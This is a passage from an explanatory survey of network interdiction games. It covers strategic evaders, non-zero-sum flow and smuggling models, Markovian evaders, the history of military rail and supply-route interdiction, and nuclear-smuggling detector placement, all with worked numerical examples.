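| 3 | b-t | s-a-t | 6 |
| 4 | b-t | s-a-t | 6 |

These are the same steps as in the Benders method for the shortest-path game, except that the evader actually travels each path. An interdictor who knew the whole network would have forced a 6-hour trip every time, so the interdictor who has to learn it causes 3 hours less delay in round 1 and 1 hour less in round 2. The total shortfall is called regret.

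The interdictor can also tell that its plan is optimal if the evader's trip takes as long as predicted. This is because every path the interdictor knows exists in the real network, so the trip length it predicts is never below the best it could achieve with full knowledge. If the trip is shorter than predicted, the evader must have used an unknown arc, which the interdictor now knows. The number of arcs is finite, so this can happen only finitely many times.

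An evader can exploit a greedy interdictor by not taking the shortest path first, which keeps some of its arcs hidden. In an example from Ketkov and Prokopyev, the path 1-2-3-4 takes 3 hours, and the paths 1-2-4 and 1-3-4 take 4 hours each. We assume the next alternative takes 10. The interdictor starts with no knowledge of the network and can block two arcs. If the evader takes the shortest path first, it reveals arcs 1-2 and 3-4. The interdictor blocks both, so the next trip takes 10 hours, for a total of 13 over the two trips. A strategic evader takes 1-2-4 first. The interdictor blocks the two arcs it has seen, and the evader then takes 1-3-4, for a total of 8 hours.

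The benefit may be temporary. In a longer version where the interdictor knows some arcs from the start, the strategic evader saves 5 hours in total, however many rounds follow, because from the third round on the interdictor blocks the same two arcs against either evader.

Ketkov and Prokopyev prove that, over two rounds against an interdictor with no initial knowledge, the evader should either take the shortest available path each time or take two different paths that each share an arc with the shortest path. If the first path shared no arc with the shortest path, the interdictor would leave the shortest path open for the second trip, and the evader could do just as well by taking the two paths in the opposite order. If the interdictor can block only one arc, taking the shortest available path each time is as good as any other strategy.

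In general, however, planning two trips is NP-hard for the evader, even on networks where the interdictor's problem is easy. Ketkov and Prokopyev therefore developed a heuristic for longer games. It beat the greedy evader on several kinds of artificial network, including when the interdictor's observations were noisy.

A network user with private information has a similar reason not to use it fully. *Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games* (2017) considers a source and a sink joined by two channels, where only the user knows which has the higher capacity. If the user took the better channel every time, the attacker could learn which one to target. Over three rounds, the user can guarantee a payoff of 6.57, and the attacker can prevent the user from getting more. In the last round, the user no longer benefits from keeping the secret, so it always takes the better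 channel unless it used channel 1 in both earlier rounds.

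## When the two sides' aims are not exact opposites

A zero-sum payoff leaves out what the two sides spend. A smuggler pays for fuel whether or not the cargo arrives, and the police don't receive that money. Dahan, Amin and Jaillet (2018), in *Probability Distributions on Partially Ordered Sets and Network Interdiction Games*, study a simultaneous game that includes such costs. The evader divides a flow among paths, pays to transport everything it sends, and loses whatever crosses an attacked arc. The interdictor may attack any number of arcs and pays for each. If S is the amount sent, D the amount delivered, T the transport bill and A the cost of the attacks, the payoffs are:

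- evader: p₁D − T
- interdictor: p₂(S − D) − A

Here p₁ is the value of a delivered unit to the evader, and p₂ the value of a stopped unit to the interdictor.

These payoffs don't add up to zero, or to any constant. Even so, the game has the same Nash equilibria as a zero-sum game, meaning the same pairs of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone:

1. Divide the evader's payoff by p₁ and the interdictor's by p₂. A change of units doesn't affect which action is best.
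2. Add A/p₂ to the evader's payoff. The evader has no influence on A, so its best replies stay the same. Its payoff is now D − T/p₁ + A/p₂.
3. Subtract S − T/p₁ from the interdictor's payoff, since the interdictor has no influence on S or T. The result is −D + T/p₁ − A/p₂, the exact opposite of the evader's.

The same steps work whenever the two payoffs can be rescaled so that their sum is one term that depends only on the evader's choice plus another that depends only on the interdictor's.

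### Equilibria from a minimum-cost circulation

The evader's equilibrium flow maximizes S − T/p₁, with the flow on each arc limited to the smaller of the arc's capacity and the cost of attacking it divided by p₂. If an arc carried more than the second of these amounts, the interdictor would gain by attacking it. Adding a return arc from t to s that earns 1 per unit of flow turns this into a minimum-cost circulation problem, in which flow goes around the network at the lowest total cost. Fast methods for solving such problems have existed for decades.

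In the example network, let each hour of travel cost 1 per truckload, let a truckload be worth 10 to either side, and let an attack on any arc cost 35. No arc should then carry more than 3.5 truckloads. The equilibrium is:

| Path | Transport cost | Truckloads sent | Chance of loss | Profit per truckload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s-a-t | 6 | 3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| s-b-t | 5 | 3 | 0.3 | 2 |
| s-a-b-t | 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |

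The interdictor attacks s-a on 40% of days, b-t on 30%, and nothing on the rest. These frequencies are the dual weights of the two arcs that carry 3.5 truckloads. The arc s-b also has a positive weight, 0.2, but its capacity of 3 limits its flow, so the weight measures the evader's profit there instead of a chance of attack. The evader earns 6 a day in total. The interdictor earns nothing on average, since an attack on s-a or b-t stops goods worth what the attack costs.

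The path s-a-b-t contains both targets, and its chance of loss reaches 0.7 only if the interdictor never attacks both on the same day. Dahan and colleagues prove that a suitable schedule exists on any network without directed loops, and give a polynomial-time method for finding one. By contrast, Matuschke proved that the fixed-path game of Bertsimas and colleagues, in which the interdictor removes a fixed number of arcs at random, is NP-hard when that number is two or more.

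### Valuable cargo and closed roads

Dahan and Amin (2016), in *Security Games in Network Flow Problems*, had earlier solved in closed form a special case in which the cost of attacking an arc equals its capacity and some maximum flow uses only the cheapest paths, which all cost α per unit. If p₁ is below α, the evader sends no flow. If p₁ is above α but p₂ is below 1, the evader sends the maximum flow and the interdictor never attacks. If p₁ is above α and p₂ is above 1, then in one equilibrium the evader sends the whole maximum flow with probability 1/p₂ and otherwise nothing, while the interdictor attacks a whole minimum cut with probability 1 − α/p₁.

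How often each side acts depends on what a truckload is worth to the other. Suppose every path in the example costs 1 per truckload and a truckload is worth 4 to either side. The evader sends 9 truckloads on a quarter of days, the interdictor attacks on three quarters, and an average of 9/16 of a truckload arrives per day. If a truckload becomes worth 8 to the evader, the interdictor attacks on seven eighths of days and average deliveries halve. The evader still sends 9 truckloads on a quarter of days, because how often it sends depends only on p₂, a truckload's value to the interdictor.

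In Hong's *Strategic Network Interdiction* (2011), the interdictor is an agency that operates the network. When the agency blocks an arc, it loses the arc's capacity, and the adversary gains the same amount from the disruption. The two sides' payoffs add up to a constant minus the adversary's transport cost, which depends only on the adversary's choice. By the test above, the game therefore has the equilibria of a zero-sum game, although Hong correctly describes it as neither zero-sum nor strictly competitive. With the numbers just used, the equilibria are the same as in Dahan and Amin's game. The closures do change the payoffs. The adversary now earns 6.75 a day on average instead of nothing, all of it from the damage the agency does to its own roads.

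Hong also limits the adversary's supply. The minimum cut is 9 and each delivered truckload causes a loss of 4, so an adversary with at most 9/4 = 2.25 truckloads can spread them in proportion to a maximum flow, and the agency can do no better than block nothing. With 2.25 truckloads, arc s-a carries 1.5, and blocking it would save 6 and cost 6. If the adversary sent all 2.25 along s-b-t, the agency could save 9 by blocking s-b at a cost of 3.

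In Hong's equilibria with a larger supply, the probability of a successful delivery falls as a power of the damage it does, much as deadlier terrorist attacks are rarer. I would not read much into the match, because the model has a family of equilibria that can match any exponent of 2 or more, and Hong picks the one that fits the data.

### Committing first

The reduction to a zero-sum game assumes that the evader cannot influence the cost of the attacks. That assumption fails if the interdictor watches the traffic before attacking. In the example where each attack costs 35, the evader can keep the flow on s-a and b-t just below 3.5 truckloads. No attack is then worth its cost, so all the truckloads arrive and the evader earns nearly 30.5 a day instead of 6, while the interdictor still earns nothing.

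*Solving Non-Zero Sum Multiagent Network Flow Security Games with Attack Costs* (Okamoto, Hazon and Sycara, 2012) found this effect in a game about convoys. In its example, a sender divides one unit of traffic between two roads, and an attacker can attack one of them. Attacking the first road does harm of 102 per unit of traffic and costs the attacker 100, while attacking the second does harm of 3 per unit and costs nothing. If both sides choose at the same time, the sender puts 103/105 of the traffic on the first road and suffers an average harm of 2.91. If the sender instead announces and commits to a very slightly smaller share, the second road becomes the better target and the harm falls to about 0.06. In a zero-sum game, this commitment would have gained the sender nothing.

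The sender can steer the attacker only if it has a choice of routes. If all traffic must use a single road with two possible ambush sites, and the attacker is indifferent between them, the sender cannot make the attacker prefer the less harmful one.

### Making smuggling unprofitable

An agency that fights illegal trade may try to make smuggling unprofitable. *Continuous Network Interdiction* (Washburn, 2006) describes a shipper who buys goods at price c and sells whatever gets through at price C. If r is the share that gets through, shipping is profitable only when r is above c/C. Finding the least effort that pushes r down to that level is Golden's version of the shortest-path game, with a target length of ln(C/c). If each unit of effort on an arc of the example network divides the share that passes by e (about 2.72), the agency needs 2 ln(C/c) units, because it takes two arcs to cover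 every path. That is about 1.39 units if the goods sell for twice their cost, and each further doubling of the selling price adds the same amount.

But C isn't fixed. When less of the product reaches the market, its price rises and shipping becomes profitable again. Washburn assumes that 1% more supply lowers the price by β%. Under this assumption, the price rises without limit as supply approaches zero, so no finite budget can end the trade completely.

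To find a sensible budget, Washburn imagines an agency that sells what it seizes, an idea prompted by illegal logging, where enforcement agencies often lack money. If the shipper sends Q, its profit is Q(rC(Q) − c), and the agency's is (1 − r)QC(Q) minus the cost of enforcement. When neither sees the other's choice, an equilibrium has to meet two conditions:

- The shipper can't gain by sending more or less, which requires (1 − β)rC(Q) = c.
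- The agency can't gain by spending more or less, so the last dollar of enforcement seizes a dollar's worth of goods.

Suppose a tonne costs the shipper 1, Q tonnes sell at 8/√Q each (so β is ½), and a unit of effort costs 4. Reducing the share to r then costs 8 ln(1/r), and the second condition becomes 8/r = QC(Q). Both conditions hold when r = 0.5 and Q = 4. The last column of the table gives the result if the agency commits to r first and the shipper then adjusts.

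| | No enforcement | Simultaneous | Agency first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share getting through | 1 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| Tonnes shipped | 16 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Price per tonne | 2 | 4 | 2.9 |
| Shipper's profit | 16 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Agency's profit | 0 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

Both sides earn more when the agency commits first, because lighter enforcement leaves it more trade to tax. This would be impossible in a zero-sum game. The simultaneous version, however, can be reduced to a zero-sum game, because the two profits add up to the market's revenue minus the purchase cost, both of which depend only on Q, minus the enforcement cost, which depends only on r. Washburn calls his solution a Nash equilibrium, but he recalculates the shipper's quantity for every r, so the solution belongs in the last column. In his example, half the goods get through, and the profits are about $30 billion for the agency and $15 billion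 for the shipper.

Washburn concedes that selling seized cocaine or ivory conflicts with the aim of reducing sales. Under his formulas, though, consumers end up with the same quantity for any given r whether the agency sells or destroys what it seizes, which partly resolves the conflict. At r = 0.5 in the example, if the agency destroys what it seizes, the shipper sends 8 tonnes, of which 4 arrive, and earns 8, compared with 4 if the agency sells it.

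If an agency destroys what it seizes and wants to minimise the amount that reaches the market, its game with the shipper can't be reduced to a zero-sum game, even when both sides move simultaneously. The shipper's revenue and the agency's loss both depend on the delivered quantity rQ, which the two sides determine together. But the price falls as rQ grows, so no change of units makes the revenue and the loss cancel.

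### Evaders who don't respond

Bank robbers heading for a hideout may not know that roadblocks exist. *Optimal Interdiction of Unreactive Markovian Evaders* models such movement as a Markov chain, in which the evader at node i takes the arc to node j with a fixed probability M_ij, however it got to i and wherever the inspectors are. An inspected arc lets through only a fraction 1 − d_ij of this traffic. If M′ is the matrix of the reduced probabilities and the row vector a holds the probabilities of starting at each node, the evader's chance of capture is

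1 − [a(I + M′ + M′² + …)]_t,

where the powers of M′ account for trips of one arc, two arcs and so on. The interdictor simply maximises this number within its budget.

If the evader in the example uses s-a-b-t on 60% of trips and each of the other paths on 20%, one inspector on a-b catches 60% of trips. An inspector on s-a alone would catch 20%, but adding one there to the inspector on a-b catches only another 5% of trips, because most of the traffic on s-a continues to a-b and is caught there anyway. Placing the second inspector on either s-b or a-t instead would add 10%.

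When evaders don't react to inspections, an extra inspector never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. A greedy plan, which adds the best single arc each time, therefore catches at least 63% as many evaders as the best plan with B inspectors. Each step closes at least 1/B of the remaining gap between the two plans, so after B steps the fraction left is at most (1 − 1/B)^B, which is less than 1/e. An earlier draft of *Optimal Interdiction of Unreactive Markovian Evaders* explains why this fails when evaders react: inspections elsewhere can push traffic onto an arc and make it more worth inspecting. In the visible game on the example network, the second sensor adds more than the first.

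Diminishing returns also save computing time. An arc's gain from an earlier round is an upper limit on its gain now, so the program can skip any arc whose earlier gain is too low. On 50 random networks with 100 nodes and a budget of ten, this cut the average number of evaluations from 31,885 to 30.

Finding the best plan remains NP-hard. Johnson and Gutfraind (2011), in *Evader Interdiction and Collateral Damage*, prove this even for a single Markovian evader, which the 2009 paper had left open. They use the vertex-cover problem, which asks whether B nodes can touch every link of a network:

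1. Start the evader at a random node. At each step it escapes to the target with probability ½ and otherwise moves to a random neighbour.
2. Place perfect inspectors on B nodes. If these touch every link, an evader who starts anywhere else either escapes at once or walks into an inspector, so the chance of capture is ½.
3. If they miss a link, an evader who starts at one end of it may reach the other end and get a second chance to escape.

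The overall chance of capture reaches a known threshold only if the inspectors' locations form a vertex cover. Johnson and Gutfraind also show that no polynomial-time method can guarantee more than the greedy plan's 63% unless P equals NP. Catching a single evader with certainty is easy, however, because it only requires a minimum cut of the part of the network that the evader might use.

Evaders who respond imperfectly fall between the two extremes. In *Tackling Stackelberg Network Interdiction against a Boundedly Rational Adversary*, Mai, Bose and colleagues (2023) use a logit model, in which the evader is more likely to choose a better route but not certain to. The defender's problem is then non-convex and involves sums over exponentially many paths. Mai and colleagues compute those sums in polynomial time by working through the network node by node, and improve the defender's plan in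 small steps.

### Planning for the worst case

The argument for assuming a perfectly informed, perfectly hostile evader is that it gives the interdictor a guaranteed minimum. In the example, the best hidden plan catches one evader in five whichever path they take. This guarantee holds even when the evader's aims are not opposite to the interdictor's, because it covers every permitted move.

The sender's plan still depends on a correct list of the moves the attacker can make. In Okamoto and colleagues' convoy game, the sender planned for one attack at a time. If the attacker can make two, the harm rises to about 100, compared with 3 if the sender had planned for two.

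The argument against is that the floor can be expensive. *Optimal Interdiction of Unreactive Markovian Evaders* argues that real evaders often fall far short of the knowledge that the worst case gives them, so the interdictor guards routes that nobody would have thought of taking. The cost shows up when the habitual evader above meets a single hidden inspector who divides the time not spent on a-b equally between s-b and a-t:

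| Time spent on a-b | Habitual evader caught | Evader who knows the odds caught |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 40% | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.6 | 0 |

The first row is the worst-case plan. The interdictor does better on average by moving away from it if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the evader is the habitual kind. The interdictor also has to know the habit, which evaders may abandon after the first few arrests. According to the paper, little evidence was known as of 2009 on how accurate either assumption was in practice.

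## Military movement

The question behind maximum-flow interdiction came from the US Air Force, for which the mathematician Ted Harris and the retired general Frank Ross studied Soviet railways. Their *Fundamentals of a Method for Evaluating Rail Net Capacities* (1955) aimed to give commanders quick estimates of how much traffic an enemy railway could still carry after various attacks.

### The bottleneck in the Soviet railways

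Each node in Harris and Ross's railway network is an operating division, a district whose staff dispatch the trains. They did not use junctions as nodes, since nothing special happens where two lines cross. A link between two neighbouring divisions represents all the lines that join them, and its capacity is the number of trains each division can pass to the other in a day. The network for the western Soviet Union and eastern Europe had 44 nodes and 105 two-way links, according to Schrijver's *On the History of the Transportation and Maximum Flow Problems* (2012).

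Harris and Ross calculated by hand that at most 163,000 tons a day could flow from the Soviet Union and Romania to Poland, Czechoslovakia and Austria. They used the flooding technique from Boldyreff's *Determination of the Maximal Steady State Flow of Traffic* (1955), which pushes as many trains as possible forward from one division to the next, then sends trains back wherever more arrive than can leave. The technique doesn't always find the greatest flow, but Harris and Ross also found a cut with the same capacity, which they labelled "the bottleneck", and this proves that no greater flow was possible.

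Away from the bottleneck, the flow of 163,000 tons used about 58% of the capacity in western Russia and 75% in Poland, Romania, Hungary and Czechoslovakia. Bombing lines there would therefore not reduce the flow until the spare capacity was gone.

Railway specialists at the time usually estimated a network's capacity by picking separate through lines and adding up what they could carry. In the example network, a specialist who picked the path s-a-b-t could add no other line, because each of the other two paths shares an arc with it. The estimate would be 2 truckloads a day, although the whole network can carry 9. If an interdictor destroyed a-b, the chosen line would be cut, but 8 truckloads a day would still arrive by the other two paths. Harris and Ross objected to the method for the same reason, that traffic can take other routes even after every through line is cut.

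Schrijver notes that Harris and Ross were looking for the cut through the railway with the least total capacity, whereas Ford and Fulkerson presented the problem as finding the greatest flow. The two problems have the same answer by the max-flow min-cut theorem. The order of events is a little unclear. Ford and Fulkerson wrote in their 1962 book that Harris posed the problem to them in the spring of 1955, but they had already credited him in their report containing the theorem, which is dated November 1954. Harris and Ross cited the theorem in their own report of October 1955, which the Air Force kept secret until 1999.

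### From railways to supply routes in the Vietnam era

Stopping all traffic requires enough bombs to remove every arc in a cut. *Removing Arcs from a Network* (Wollmer, 1964) considers an interdictor that can remove only n arcs, and shows how to choose the ones that reduce the maximum flow most. The paper suggests using the answer to see how badly road repairs or traffic accidents would disrupt a transport system, and perhaps to decide where to build new roads, but it doesn't mention bombing. Its method uses the dual of a planar network, where removing an arc sets its length to zero. It gives each node of the dual n + 1 labels, which are the lengths of the shortest routes with up to 0, 1, 2, ..., n arcs set to zero length. Every arc takes the same effort to remove, and a removed arc carries nothing.

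During the Vietnam War, researchers modelled attacks as air sorties instead of removals. In *Optimal allocation of air strikes for interdiction of a transportation network*, Mustin (1967) limited the number of sorties and asked how many to send against each target. In *Optimal interdiction of a supply network*, McMasters and Mustin (1970) developed this into a method for minimising the capacity of an enemy's supply network within a total budget. They assumed that damage to an arc is proportional to effort until the arc reaches a minimum capacity, which further attacks cannot reduce.

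Preston (1972), in *Interdiction of a Transportation Network*, assumed exponential damage instead, so that each further sortie against a target does less than the one before. In the example, if one sortie removes up to 3 truckloads of capacity from an arc, with no minimum, the best plans with one, two and three sorties leave a flow of 6, 3 and 0. If each sortie halves its arc's remaining capacity, the best plans leave 6, 4.5 and 3, and no number of sorties stops the flow completely. Preston also let the planner choose the number of aircraft, which makes sense when each extra sortie achieves less.

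Ghare, Montgomery and Turner (1971), in *Optimal interdiction policy for a flow network*, returned to interdiction by complete removal. In their model, a field commander faces an enemy on several battlefields and wants to minimise the total war material flowing through the enemy's supply system per unit of time. They solved the problem by branch and bound. This total treats a ton of material as equally useful on every battlefield. Harris and Ross had made a similar simplification by counting tons without distinguishing fuel from other supplies.

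*Improving single strike effectiveness for network interdiction* (Whiteman, 1999) describes an approach developed for US Strategic Command. An integer program first selects an efficient set of targets, making a yes-or-no choice for each candidate. Linear programming and a probabilistic model then evaluate and improve the set. The method plans a single strike, so it has to allow in advance for attacks that fail.

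Planners may also want more than one plan to choose from. Boyle (1998) listed near-optimal plans for planar networks, so that a commander could choose one based on the risk to the attacking forces or the harm to civilians. Royset and Wood's frontier gives a plan for each budget. They wrote their own algorithm partly so that a hastily organised headquarters wouldn't have to worry about software licences.

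A ranked list of targets can mislead, although it would be simpler. With the sortie costs used earlier for the flow game, the best target is a-b for one sortie, b-t for two and s-a for three, so each plan drops the previous target. Alderson, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Sometimes There Is No "Most-Vital" Arc*, revisit Wollmer's problem to make a similar point about ranking the parts of a system.

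### Delay, throughput or losses

Wollmer (1963), in *Some Methods for Determining the Most Vital Link in a Railway Network*, gave a rule for choosing whether to reduce the enemy's rail capacity or lengthen its trips, based on how many trains the enemy has. If it has as many trains as it can use, the tracks limit deliveries, so the interdictor should attack the link whose loss reduces capacity most. If trains are scarce, the interdictor should force them to take the longest routes, because a train on a long trip makes fewer deliveries.

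The example network shows the switch. Suppose each truck drives around the clock and takes as long to return as it took to arrive. The table gives the greatest average number of truckloads delivered per day:

| Arc destroyed | One truck | Two trucks | Unlimited trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.2 | 5.3 | 9 |
| s-a | 2.4 | 3 | 3 |
| s-b | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| a-b | 2.4 | 4.5 | 8 |
| a-t | 3.2 | 4 | 4 |
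| b-t | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The best target is b-t against one truck, as in the shortest-path game, but it changes to s-a with just two trucks, as in the flow game.

A deadline can make delay matter even if the enemy has plenty of trucks. Derbes counts only the supplies that arrive before a cutoff time, since ammunition that arrives after a battle can't be used in it. If a battle starts in 5 hours, a truck that leaves now along s-a-t arrives too late. Both other paths end with b-t, so destroying that arc stops all the supplies that could have arrived in time.

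Throughput matters only if the enemy needs most of it. If the troops at t need 3 truckloads a day, destroying s-a doesn't affect them. A RAND memorandum on air interdiction compared the capacity needed to move an infantry division with the capacity needed to deliver its daily combat supplies. By road, the move used 6 to 8 times as large a share of capacity, although the comparison used the road's surge capacity for the move and its average capacity for supplies. By rail, the move needed 127 to 145 times as much capacity. An attack that leaves enough capacity for supplies may therefore still prevent an army from moving its divisions quickly.

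Some interdiction aims to stop people rather than reduce tonnage. Wollmer (1968) wrote a program for placing ground forces against infiltrators who know where the forces are and take the path with the best chance of getting through. This is the visible-sensor game with ground forces in place of sensors.

### Convoys under continuing attack

In a long campaign, attacks may destroy only a tiny share of the cargo and leave the roads open. Delay and throughput then hardly change, and the two sides compete over how often convoys are hit. Washburn modelled this with roadside bombs in mind, in the 2006 paper that also presents the economic model of smuggling. The interdictor spreads its attacks over the arcs, while the evader runs convoys and sends units to clear the roads, and both sides continue indefinitely.

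Each threat on a road stays there until a convoy sets it off, a clearing unit removes it, or it disappears for some other reason. The payoff is the rate at which convoys take lethal hits:

Σ x_k v_k, where v_k = α_k d_k / (d_k + β_k y_k + t_k).

Here x_k is the interdictor's effort on arc k, and y_k is the number of clearing units there. Convoys, clearing units and other causes remove a threat at rates d_k, β_k y_k and t_k, respectively. The fraction d_k / (d_k + β_k y_k + t_k) is therefore the share of threats that convoys meet first, and α_k is the harm a unit of effort does when a convoy meets the threat.

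The evader can find its best clearing plan without knowing the interdictor's total effort, X:

1. For a fixed clearing plan, v_k is the number of hits that the interdictor gets per unit of effort on arc k. It does best by using only the arcs where v_k is highest, which gives X times the highest v_k.
2. The evader therefore wants to make the highest v_k as low as possible.
3. Changing X multiplies the result of every clearing plan by the same factor, so the best plan stays the best.

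Suppose two roads differ only in their traffic, and convoys remove threats at a rate of 4 on the busy road and 1 on the quiet road. The evader has five clearing units, each removing threats at a rate of 1, and nothing else removes them. The evader does best with four units on the busy road and one on the quiet road, so that convoys meet half of the threats on each. If the evader divided its units equally, convoys would meet 62% of the threats on the busy road. An interdictor with twice the resources would cause twice as many hits, but the best division would still be four and one.

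The order of play doesn't matter in this game, because the payoff is linear in the interdictor's effort and convex in the evader's. Each side can use a fixed plan and let the other see it. This result depends on Washburn's assumption that other considerations determine the traffic on each road and that losses don't change that traffic.

If the evader can also choose the routes, the order matters again. In Washburn's example, there are two identical roads, each side has one unit of effort to divide between them, and the evader has one unit of traffic. If the interdictor commits first, it divides its effort equally, the evader puts all its traffic and clearance effort on one road, and the payoff is 1/6. If the evader commits first, it has to divide both its traffic and its effort equally, and the payoff is 1/4. Washburn plans for the second case, because an interdictor would eventually notice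 that convoys were using only one road.

For light traffic, Washburn assumes the evader can hide each convoy's route. In his artificial examples, this secrecy slightly reduced the number of clearing units needed for a given level of safety.

### Repair, rerouting and the evidence from war

Most of these models are static, so a destroyed bridge stays destroyed. Derbes, reviewing the field in 1997, found only one earlier paper that dealt with repair time, Wollmer's *Algorithms for Targeting Strikes in a Lines-of-Communication Network* (1970). In Wollmer's model, a strike temporarily raises the cost of using an arc and reduces its capacity. His rule for a single strike multiplies the repair time by the extra cost of moving goods during the repair, then adds the repair cost.

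Repair times can change the best target. In the example, losing s-a reduces deliveries by 6 truckloads a day and losing a-t reduces them by 5. If engineers can reopen s-a in one day but need two for a-t, destroying a-t prevents the delivery of 10 truckloads, compared with 6 for s-a.

Derbes included repair by copying every node for each time period. An arc then leads from one place at its departure time to another at its arrival time, and an attack closes an arc's copies until the repair is finished. The solution is a schedule of when to attack each arc and when to attack it again. These copies make the network much larger. Derbes's largest test network had 40,400 nodes and 153,419 arcs, and the heuristic took about 29 minutes on it. The heuristic found near-optimal plans for 13 of 24 test networks.

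Flow games oversimplify rerouting, because the capacity of one line can depend on what happens to another. Harris and Ross described two terminals joined by a direct line that carries 30 trains a day and a detour that carries 10. If the direct line were lost, a flow model would predict 10 trains a day. They thought 15 to 18 might get through, because the terminals had the staff and equipment for 40 and could push more trains along the detour. They also noted that repair crews, bypasses and a willingness to ignore safety rules help keep a bombed railway running. Their calculation left these out and treated capacities as steady, an assumption they considered reasonable in peacetime but not in war.

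The data were also rough. Harris and Ross put the capacity of a double-track main line in the Soviet Union at 20 to 30 trains a day. For traffic to Germany, they found a tighter bottleneck of 152,000 tons at the river Oder. That is only 7% below the main bottleneck's capacity of 163,000 tons, so modest errors in the estimates could have changed which of the two was tighter.

There is evidence that interdiction has worked in war, but it is of little use for judging the models. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Interdiction* credits air attacks with delaying German armour after the Normandy landings of 1944. Only five armoured divisions had reached the area after two weeks, and one division's commander said he lost 130 trucks, 40 of them carrying fuel, by the end of the first day of travel. The attacks came ten years before the max-flow min-cut theorem, and the losses included vehicles on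 the move, which the models of destroyed roads ignore. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that interdiction can win wars but is "not quick or easy", and notes that historians still debate the effects of the strategic bombing that began long before the landings.

Neither account compares targets chosen with a model to targets chosen by experienced staff, so it is unclear whether a campaign succeeded because of the number of aircraft, the enemy's shortage of fuel or the choice of bridges. Whiteman's work for Strategic Command shows that planners wanted such models, which is weaker evidence than a record of results. The computing tests by Derbes and by Royset and Wood measure how fast an algorithm finds a plan and how close that plan is to the model's optimum, not whether the model describes a war correctly.

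An advancing army may need bridges it has destroyed. In *Network Shaping*, Barrow argues that network flow models handle this change from interdiction to restoration poorly because earlier work didn't show how attacks affect later repairs.

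## Smuggling of drugs and nuclear material

A drug trafficker who loses one load can make up for it with the next, so an interdictor tries to reduce the total amount of drugs that gets through. A single successful trip with nuclear material could lead to a disaster, so the interdictor tries to minimize the probability that a smuggler evades detection on each trip.

A detection rate can look good by one standard and poor by another. If inspectors catch 11% of trips and all loads are the same size, they stop 11% of the drugs, and a trafficker who makes ten trips has about a 69% chance of losing at least one load. At the same rate, a nuclear smuggler who makes a single trip has an 89% chance of getting through.

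### Radiation detectors at borders

The US Department of Energy started the Second Line of Defense programme in 1998 to help other countries, beginning with Russia, detect radioactive material at border crossings, airports and seaports. The first line of defence was security at the sites that stored the material. The programme supplied radiation portal monitors, large fixed detectors that vehicles or people pass through. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration later renamed it Nuclear Smuggling Detection and Deterrence.

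Los Alamos National Laboratory used the sensor model of Morton, Pan and Saeger to study where the programme's detectors would be most useful. The model suits the problem because portal monitors are hard to hide and officials must choose sites without knowing where the next smuggler will start.

Nehme tested the single-border version of the model on 136 road crossings into the continental United States from Canada and Mexico. He combined seven starting points in each neighbouring country with ten destinations in the United States to get 140 possible smugglers. Without a detector, the probability of evasion at each crossing depended on how vulnerable the crossing seemed. A detector multiplied this probability by 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, depending on the test.

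Detectors that miss three smugglers in four can reduce evasion by at most a quarter, even with one at every crossing.

As the budget grew, the evasion probability fell in uneven steps, with large drops at 11, 34 and 97 detectors. At each of these budgets, the interdictor had just enough detectors to finish covering a group of neighbouring crossings. As with the two bridges in the earlier example, leaving one crossing in a group open makes the detectors at the others almost useless.

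This is also why the best set of 11 crossings need not contain the best set of 10. Ten detectors can't close a group of 11 neighbouring crossings, so the interdictor does better to put them where crossings are further apart and smugglers must take a longer detour to reach an open one. With an eleventh detector, the interdictor can close the whole group, so the best plan is to put all 11 there.

An agency that buys detectors over several years can avoid moving them by following nested plans, in which each larger plan keeps the detector locations of the smaller ones. Nehme finds such plans by putting a price on each detector. Each step from one plan to the next also gives the greatest possible reduction in evasion per unit of extra cost. But these plans exist only for some budgets.

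With better detectors, a small budget increase can change the best plan more. When the budget rose from 96 to 97, the best plan moved many detectors from one group of crossings to another in every test except the one with the weakest detectors. Those detectors posed too little risk to make a smuggler take a long detour, so closing the second group was less useful.

The larger problems were difficult for standard software. With 90 detectors, a commercial solver had not finished a basic version of the program after two hours, while Nehme's method took 2.6 seconds. It works as follows:

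1. For each possible smuggler, find the best use of the detectors if that smuggler were certain to come. No plan within the budget can push the smuggler's evasion probability below this level.
2. Remove every outcome that the budget can't achieve. For example, ten detectors can't force a smuggler to use their twentieth choice of crossing.
3. Pick a group of crossings that seems worth closing, and split the problem into two cases. In one, every crossing in the group has a detector. In the other, at least one crossing is open.
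4. In the first case, the group uses up part of the budget, which rules out more outcomes elsewhere. In the second, remove every outcome that requires closing the whole group.
5. Solve each case with ordinary software, or split it again.

Step 3 speeds up the search because it handles many crossings at once. A standard solver handles them one at a time, and guarding a single crossing in a group has little effect on the result.

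Nehme also tested a model with detectors at the borders of both Russia and the United States. This is closer to the Second Line of Defense, which put its detectors abroad. If the interdictor knows which smuggler is coming, a computer can still find the best placement in polynomial time. But a smuggler may now pass two detectors, so the result again depends on whether the detectors fail independently.

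### Reported nuclear incidents

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps a database of incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside official control. It covers theft, loss and improper disposal as well as smuggling. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025. The agency considers 359 of these likely to involve trafficking or malicious use, and could not determine the intent in another 24%. Nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium was involved in 14% of the incidents. Most seizures of material that could potentially be used in weapons involved grams, and a few involved kilograms, most recently in 1994.

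Changes from year to year are hard to interpret. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) reports 236 incidents for 2025, up from 147 in 2024, but the IAEA attributes the rise to retrospective reporting. The IAEA (2025) considered three of the 2024 incidents likely to involve trafficking or malicious use and lacked the information to judge 21 others.

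Of the 730 thefts and attempted thefts recorded since 1993, almost 55% occurred during authorised transport, and in the past decade the share was nearly 70%. A model of the smuggling of radioactive material should therefore let trips start along transport routes as well as at storage sites. Most of the stolen or lost items were radioactive sources for industry or medicine, which can't fuel a nuclear weapon but could contaminate an area.

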